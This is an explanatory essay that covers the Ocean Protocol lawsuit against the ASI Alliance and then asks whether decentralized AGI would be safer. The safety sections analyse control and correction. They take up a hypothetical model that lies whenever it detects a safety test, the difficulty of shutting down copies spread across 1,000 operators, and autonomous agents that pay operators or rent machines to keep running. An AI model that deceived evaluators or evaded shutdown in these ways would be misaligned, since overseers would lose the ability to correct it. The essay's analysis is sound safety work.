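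The plaintiffs argue that Ocean called OceanDAO "fully decentralized and autonomous" and promised that smart contracts would distribute its tokens as rewards, even though a small group could move the tokens at will. They say FET and AGIX holders relied on that promise when they voted for the merger. Preston Byrne, the lawyer for Ocean's foundation, called the case "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media.

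Goertzel was more restrained than Sheikh. He told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's recent actions had left him "very unpleasantly surprised" but that he would leave the legal side to the lawyers. He added that the Alliance was still making progress towards decentralized AGI "with new advances every day." He did not say what the episode meant for the democratic development he had promised in 2024.

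In February 2026 Ocean's co-founders and an associated organisation asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that it had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. As of May, Law360 listed no ruling from Judge Dale E. Ho, who has the case. So no court has decided whether Ocean misled anyone, or whether its published plans for the tokens were a binding promise.

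### Did Ocean's sales sink FET?

The plaintiffs blame Ocean for depressing the price. They allege sales of 263 million FET, more than 10% of the tokens then in circulation, and selling that many would normally push a price down.

Ocean can't be responsible for most of the fall in FET's price. FET was worth about 67 cents when Ocean Expeditions received its tokens, already some 80% below its March 2024 peak. The price then fell about 60% more, to 26 cents in late October. Ocean may have caused part of that later fall, but a lender to Interactive Strength was also selling FET that October. On the day Ocean announced its exit, FET fell only about 3.8%.

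If Ocean is right that its partners were also selling, it was one cause among several. Dividing the blame would require the dates and sizes of each party's sales, but so far the public has mostly seen transfers rather than sales.

### Would a vote have helped?

OCEAN holders did not vote on the merger, and the central point against Ocean is still the Alliance's request for evidence of a vote on the conversion. The failure came at the earlier step of deciding whether to ask the holders at all. Critics of token voting sometimes treat the Ocean affair as proof that it doesn't work, but token voting can hardly have failed here if nobody held a vote.

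A vote might not have changed much, though. The treasury held 661 million OCEAN, about 47% of the supply. With one vote per token and no rule to stop the treasury from voting, its keyholders could have approved their own plan even if every other voter opposed it, unless turnout passed 94%. If they had lost, they would still have had the keys needed to move the tokens. The plaintiffs say Ocean promised that a smart contract would pay out rewards by fixed rules. That arrangement would have protected the community better than a vote, because no keyholder could have redirected the tokens.

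## Would decentralization make advanced AI safer?

Goertzel wants to run AGI on a network that no person, company or government could take over, much as fixed rules would have made Ocean's treasury hard to seize. But an AGI protected in this way may also be impossible to correct.

### The Alliance's argument

In its own documents, the ASI Alliance argues only briefly that decentralization would make advanced AI safer. It begins its documentation with the principle that AI must be "open, decentralized, and built for the benefit of all sentient beings," and elsewhere puts its hopes in "collective wisdom and diverse perspectives." The ethics section of the 2024 addendum to its vision paper covers data security, transparency, community feedback and inclusion, but not what to do if an AI escapes human control.

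Goertzel's essays go much further. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Advanced AI is coming, and nobody can enforce a worldwide pause.
2. The chief danger is that a few companies or governments will control it and use it for profit or domination.
3. An AI with many owners and contributors will have broader values than one built for a single company or army.
4. Outsiders can inspect an open system and catch dangerous changes early.
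5. No one can seize the whole system, or copy enough of it to be dangerous, because its abilities depend on the live network.

Goertzel concludes that an open, decentralized AGI is less likely to end in catastrophe than a closed one, though he writes that decentralization prevents some problems and invites others. He also sets a lower target than many safety researchers do. He would settle for an AI that never destroys or cruelly harms humanity, even if its other values are alien to us, an outcome he calls "acatastrophe."

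The fourth premise depends mostly on the design of Hyperon rather than on decentralization. Hyperon records much of its reasoning as logical steps that people can read, and a single company could get the same benefit by running it in its own data centre. Spreading an ordinary neural network across many machines would not make it easier to understand.

### People who misuse AI

*The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on the futurist blog dw2, distinguishes the danger of a misaligned superintelligence from the danger of the few humans who will control systems close to AGI. Goertzel has always worried more about the humans. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he wrote that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about an AI that suddenly improves itself beyond anyone's control.

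Goertzel still thinks decentralization would make advanced AI safer. In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked him how power would balance among many superhuman AIs. Goertzel said the most dangerous period would come earlier, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would fight to control systems about as smart as themselves. He asked whether we should be more afraid of many groups in every country having such systems, or of Trump, Xi and Putin each having a big one.

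Decentralization does help with this risk, because a president would find it harder to order thousands of operators in dozens of countries to hand over a model than to order one company. Large token holders could still take control from inside, and Goertzel accepts that nobody has solved this problem.

The bigger problem is that spreading AI widely gives it to more people who might misuse it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Goertzel himself gives the example of a terrorist group that might need an AI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network to design a bioweapon. The network can't recall a virus after its release, even if it is cleverer overall. He replies that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent this either, since spies and reverse engineers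 would get hold of a company's AI.

People outside the crypto world defend both sides of this trade-off, though the two pieces cited here are not about the Alliance. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* warns against a single dominant AI project but grants that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on safety standards. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is cautiously optimistic about even one or a few people controlling a superintelligence, arguing that people tend to become better under good circumstances.

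Ownership can also be shared without an ownerless network. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary corporations develop AGI, with shareholders from around the world, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. This would spread the profits and some of the control, and a court could still order the company to stop. It would do less to protect against the government that makes the rules.

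### An AI that escapes control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Developers train today's neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right. They don't choose the goals that result, and may not be able to tell what those goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it makes little difference who builds a superintelligence. Their argument is about AI in general, not the Alliance in particular.

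Goertzel has been answering versions of this argument since 2010, when he broke the institute's view (it was then called the Singularity Institute) into four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something terrible.
- An AI at a certain level will probably improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that humans can't stop.
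- Unless someone has proved the AI safe beforehand, such a takeoff will probably end badly for us.

He found the first claim plausible and doubted the rest. He wrote that human values have survived constant change, and that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it is likely. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, partly because nobody can turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying how they behave, and then deciding together what to do next, with a pause as one option.

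That plan needs time between the early systems and the dangerous ones. Goertzel told Shapira that he now expects human-level AGI around 2029 and something significantly superhuman six to twelve months later, possibly sooner. This is consistent with his 2010 essay, which allowed for a fast takeoff once an AI had reached human level. But that timeline would leave humanity perhaps a year to do the studying and deciding.

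Goertzel replied to the book in 2025 with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He says that people will build "mind children" that start out with some version of human values, rather than pick a mind at random. He adds that an AGI shaped and governed by thousands or millions of different people is "technically safer," much as open-source software is often safer than closed software.

The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Many programmers can find a bug in open code because they can see what each line does and agree on what it should do. But they can have every number in a neural network and still not know what it will do, and they may disagree about what it should do. A supporter of decentralization wrote in CryptoSlate that Bitcoin gave strangers a way to agree on a record, but "we don't yet have a consensus protocol" for intent and ethics.

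More importantly, having many contributors affects the builders' goals, while alignment is about whether the AI pursues those goals. A million people could agree on admirable goals and still train a system that pursues something else.

Goertzel expects superintelligences to merge into a "mindplex," something between a society and a single mind, because he thinks cooperation solves more problems than conflict. Shapira asked whether the mindplex would be safe because the AIs in it balanced one another, or because each of them cared about humans. Goertzel said he was counting on the AIs to care. He agreed that a mindplex could be malevolent if they didn't.

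He believes he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. But he hasn't managed to extend the argument to systems that are barely at human level, and he hasn't convinced himself that an AI that starts out nasty would become kind. So his answer to this risk depends on getting the first AGI's values right. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do that, and decentralization doesn't help much with it.

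Goertzel's better reply is that Hyperon isn't much like current techniques. If its goals and reasoning are readable, the argument about neural networks would apply to it less strongly. But OmegaClaw, the Hyperon-based agent he is proudest of, currently relies on standard large language models for much of its ability.

dw2 is one of the few commentators on safety to mention the Alliance's technology by name, and lists AI running on ASI:Chain among designs that might avoid the dangers of AGI. The reason given is that such designs could lack autonomy and a will of their own. Goertzel, however, describes the AGIs he wants as "living, self-organizing systems" that seek survival and self-transcendence.

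### What a blockchain can prove

Some of the confidence in decentralized AI comes from the idea that blockchains make systems trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that blockchains and related tools can certify which program produced an output and, through a tool called an oracle, that the program fetched its data from a particular website. If the program looks up the weather in New York, the oracle can confirm which site the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

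The same limit applies to an AI's answers. Suppose a model has learned to lie about its plans whenever it detects a safety test. A certificate would prove that this exact model produced the answer and that nobody had tampered with it, but not that the answer was a lie or that acting on it would be dangerous.

These certificates could still be useful for safety. If an independent auditor has tested one version of a model, a certificate could show the public that the company is still running that version. The survey also argues that safeguards inside a model will be inadequate once AI agents can act on their own and control infrastructure, and that verified execution could protect the systems around the model. A centralized company could use both certificates and verified execution too. The survey found that mainstream AI developers have so far made little use of crypto's more distinctive ideas,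 such as decentralized governance.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, described a related difficulty in his 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. It concerns AI models that enforce the rules of a crypto system, for example by judging whether a transaction is fraudulent. Users can't verify a secret model, but if the model is public, attackers can download it, test inputs on their own computers until one fools it, and then use that input on the real system.

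Goertzel's fourth and fifth premises conflict in a similar way. He acknowledges that anyone can copy an open model and train away its good behaviour. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes to prevent this by protecting Hyperon's "inference controller," which chooses each reasoning step. The network would split the controller into encrypted pieces on many machines. The machines would then choose each step together through secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without revealing their separate pieces.

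The controller would then never exist in readable form on any one machine, which would prevent a thief from copying it there but also prevent an inspector from reading it. Goertzel's design includes audit records and proofs that disclose selected facts. These would help, but the public would still see less of the controller than of any other part of the system, even though it is the part that most needs inspecting.

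### Withdrawing a model from 1,000 machines

Suppose developers release an AI model, and a month later researchers discover that it deceives its users. A single company might run the model, or 1,000 independent operators might each have a full copy.

| Step | One company | 1,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the deception | Staff investigate, and may keep the results secret | Anyone with a copy can test it and publish the results |
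| Decide to withdraw it | Executives decide, or a court orders them to | Operators or token holders may vote, but the vote doesn't switch anything off |
| Stop it | Engineers shut down the company's servers | Each operator has to shut down a machine |
| Replace it | The company gives all its customers an earlier model | Each operator decides whether to install one |
| Check that it is gone | Staff check the servers and look for stolen copies | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |

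The network may do better at the first step, because a company has a commercial reason to play down the problem and outsiders might never hear of it. After that, the company has a large advantage if it wants to act or a government can make it act. It loses most of this advantage if thieves have already taken the model or the company has published it for download.

Even very cooperative operators would probably leave some copies running. If 1,000 operators each run one copy and each independently has a 99% chance of complying with a request to stop, about ten copies will keep running on average. The chance that all 1,000 stop is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If each operator's chance of complying is 99.9%, the chance that all of them stop is still only 37%. A single remaining copy might be enough to cause serious harm if the AI could copy itself or design a weapon, though ten copies of a dishonest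 chatbot might not matter much.

Operators who earn tokens by running the model would also lose income by stopping. The AI might pay them itself. Crypto accounts don't require a name or registration, so an agent with its own funds could rent new machines as old ones shut down. The survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but calls for more research on which of these threats are realistic.

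Goertzel's split controller would change the numbers a good deal. Suppose the AI can work only when at least 700 of the 1,000 machines take part. Then any 301 operators can stop it by refusing, even if the other 699 want to continue. In general, if *k* machines out of *n* are needed to run the system, *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it. A high *k* makes the AI harder to seize and easier to switch off, but also easier to sabotage, since the same 301 operators could shut down a good system or demand payment to keep it going.

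Buterin also thought an AI run under encryption by a decentralized group could have a natural kill switch and refuse malicious requests. He considered this a long-term possibility and advised caution wherever the stakes were high.

This is the best technical answer to the objection that nobody can stop an ownerless AI, but it is still only a proposal. It also protects only the controller, and each machine would go on doing its ordinary reasoning. Goertzel lists several ways it could fail: one person could secretly run hundreds of the machines, a carelessly written log file could expose the controller, or someone could train an imitation by watching the network's behaviour for long enough. A new network would also lack most of this protection, which is a serious weakness if the early period is as dangerous as he thinks.

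Decentralization could also make it harder for victims to hold anyone liable. Someone harmed by the deceptive model could sue the company, which has an address and money. If the network ran the model, the victim might have to choose whether to sue the developers, 1,000 operators in many countries or everyone who holds the token. The Ocean defendants have already argued that a New York court has no jurisdiction over a decentralized organization.

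Critics who raise these problems are mostly writing about ownerless AI in general. Their objections apply to what the Alliance hopes to build on ASI:Chain, not to the Alliance today, which has foundations, directors and well-known leaders whom a court could find. Fetch.ai could also presumably withdraw its closed model, ASI:One, much as any other company would.

### The race, and who can train a leading model

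Bostrom raised another objection to openness in an earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer that is far ahead can spend months on safety before taking a dangerous step without losing its lead. Publishing code and methods lets rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety. He also thought that openness had benefits, especially in the short term, and that sharing safety methods was good.

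Goertzel replies that secrets leak within months anyway. He also expects an open network to advance faster as more people join, so it could outpace any hostile copy. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, Goertzel said yes, because he expects his own group to reach AGI first.

His argument depends on that expectation. A safe decentralized AI offers little protection if the most powerful models belong to someone else, and leading models have so far come from huge data centres. Training over the internet is harder because the machines must keep exchanging updates over slow connections.

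The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest decentralized training projects had used about a thousandth as much computing power as leading models. But the projects' computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI thought networks of that size were technically possible but would be very hard to assemble.

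A newer example is Covenant-72B, which the Templar project trained in 2026 using Bittensor, a network outside the Alliance. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twentieth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralized training is feasible, and still needs to compare its cost directly with that of centralized training.

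Goertzel hopes to avoid this contest. He says Hyperon can run on ordinary computers. He also says a training method called predictive coding would suit scattered machines better than the standard method, because each part of the network learns mostly from its neighbours. Researchers have studied predictive coding for years but haven't scaled it up. Goertzel also told Shapira that his project needs "a lot more compute."

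If Goertzel succeeds, he will also help to make his first premise true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed that leading laboratories prepare a way to slow down together and verify that the others have stopped. Goertzel says this could work only if AGI needs giant data centres that inspectors can find, and that Hyperon would let AGI run without them. But then anybody could run an AGI, including people who have no interest in the Alliance's network or its rules.

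He thinks a pause is hopeless because governments won't cooperate, and he may be right that they won't. In 2010, some commenters on his blog told him they hoped his AGI project would fail, which he found extreme. Anyone who wants to keep a pause possible still has a reason to hope that AGI won't run on ordinary computers.
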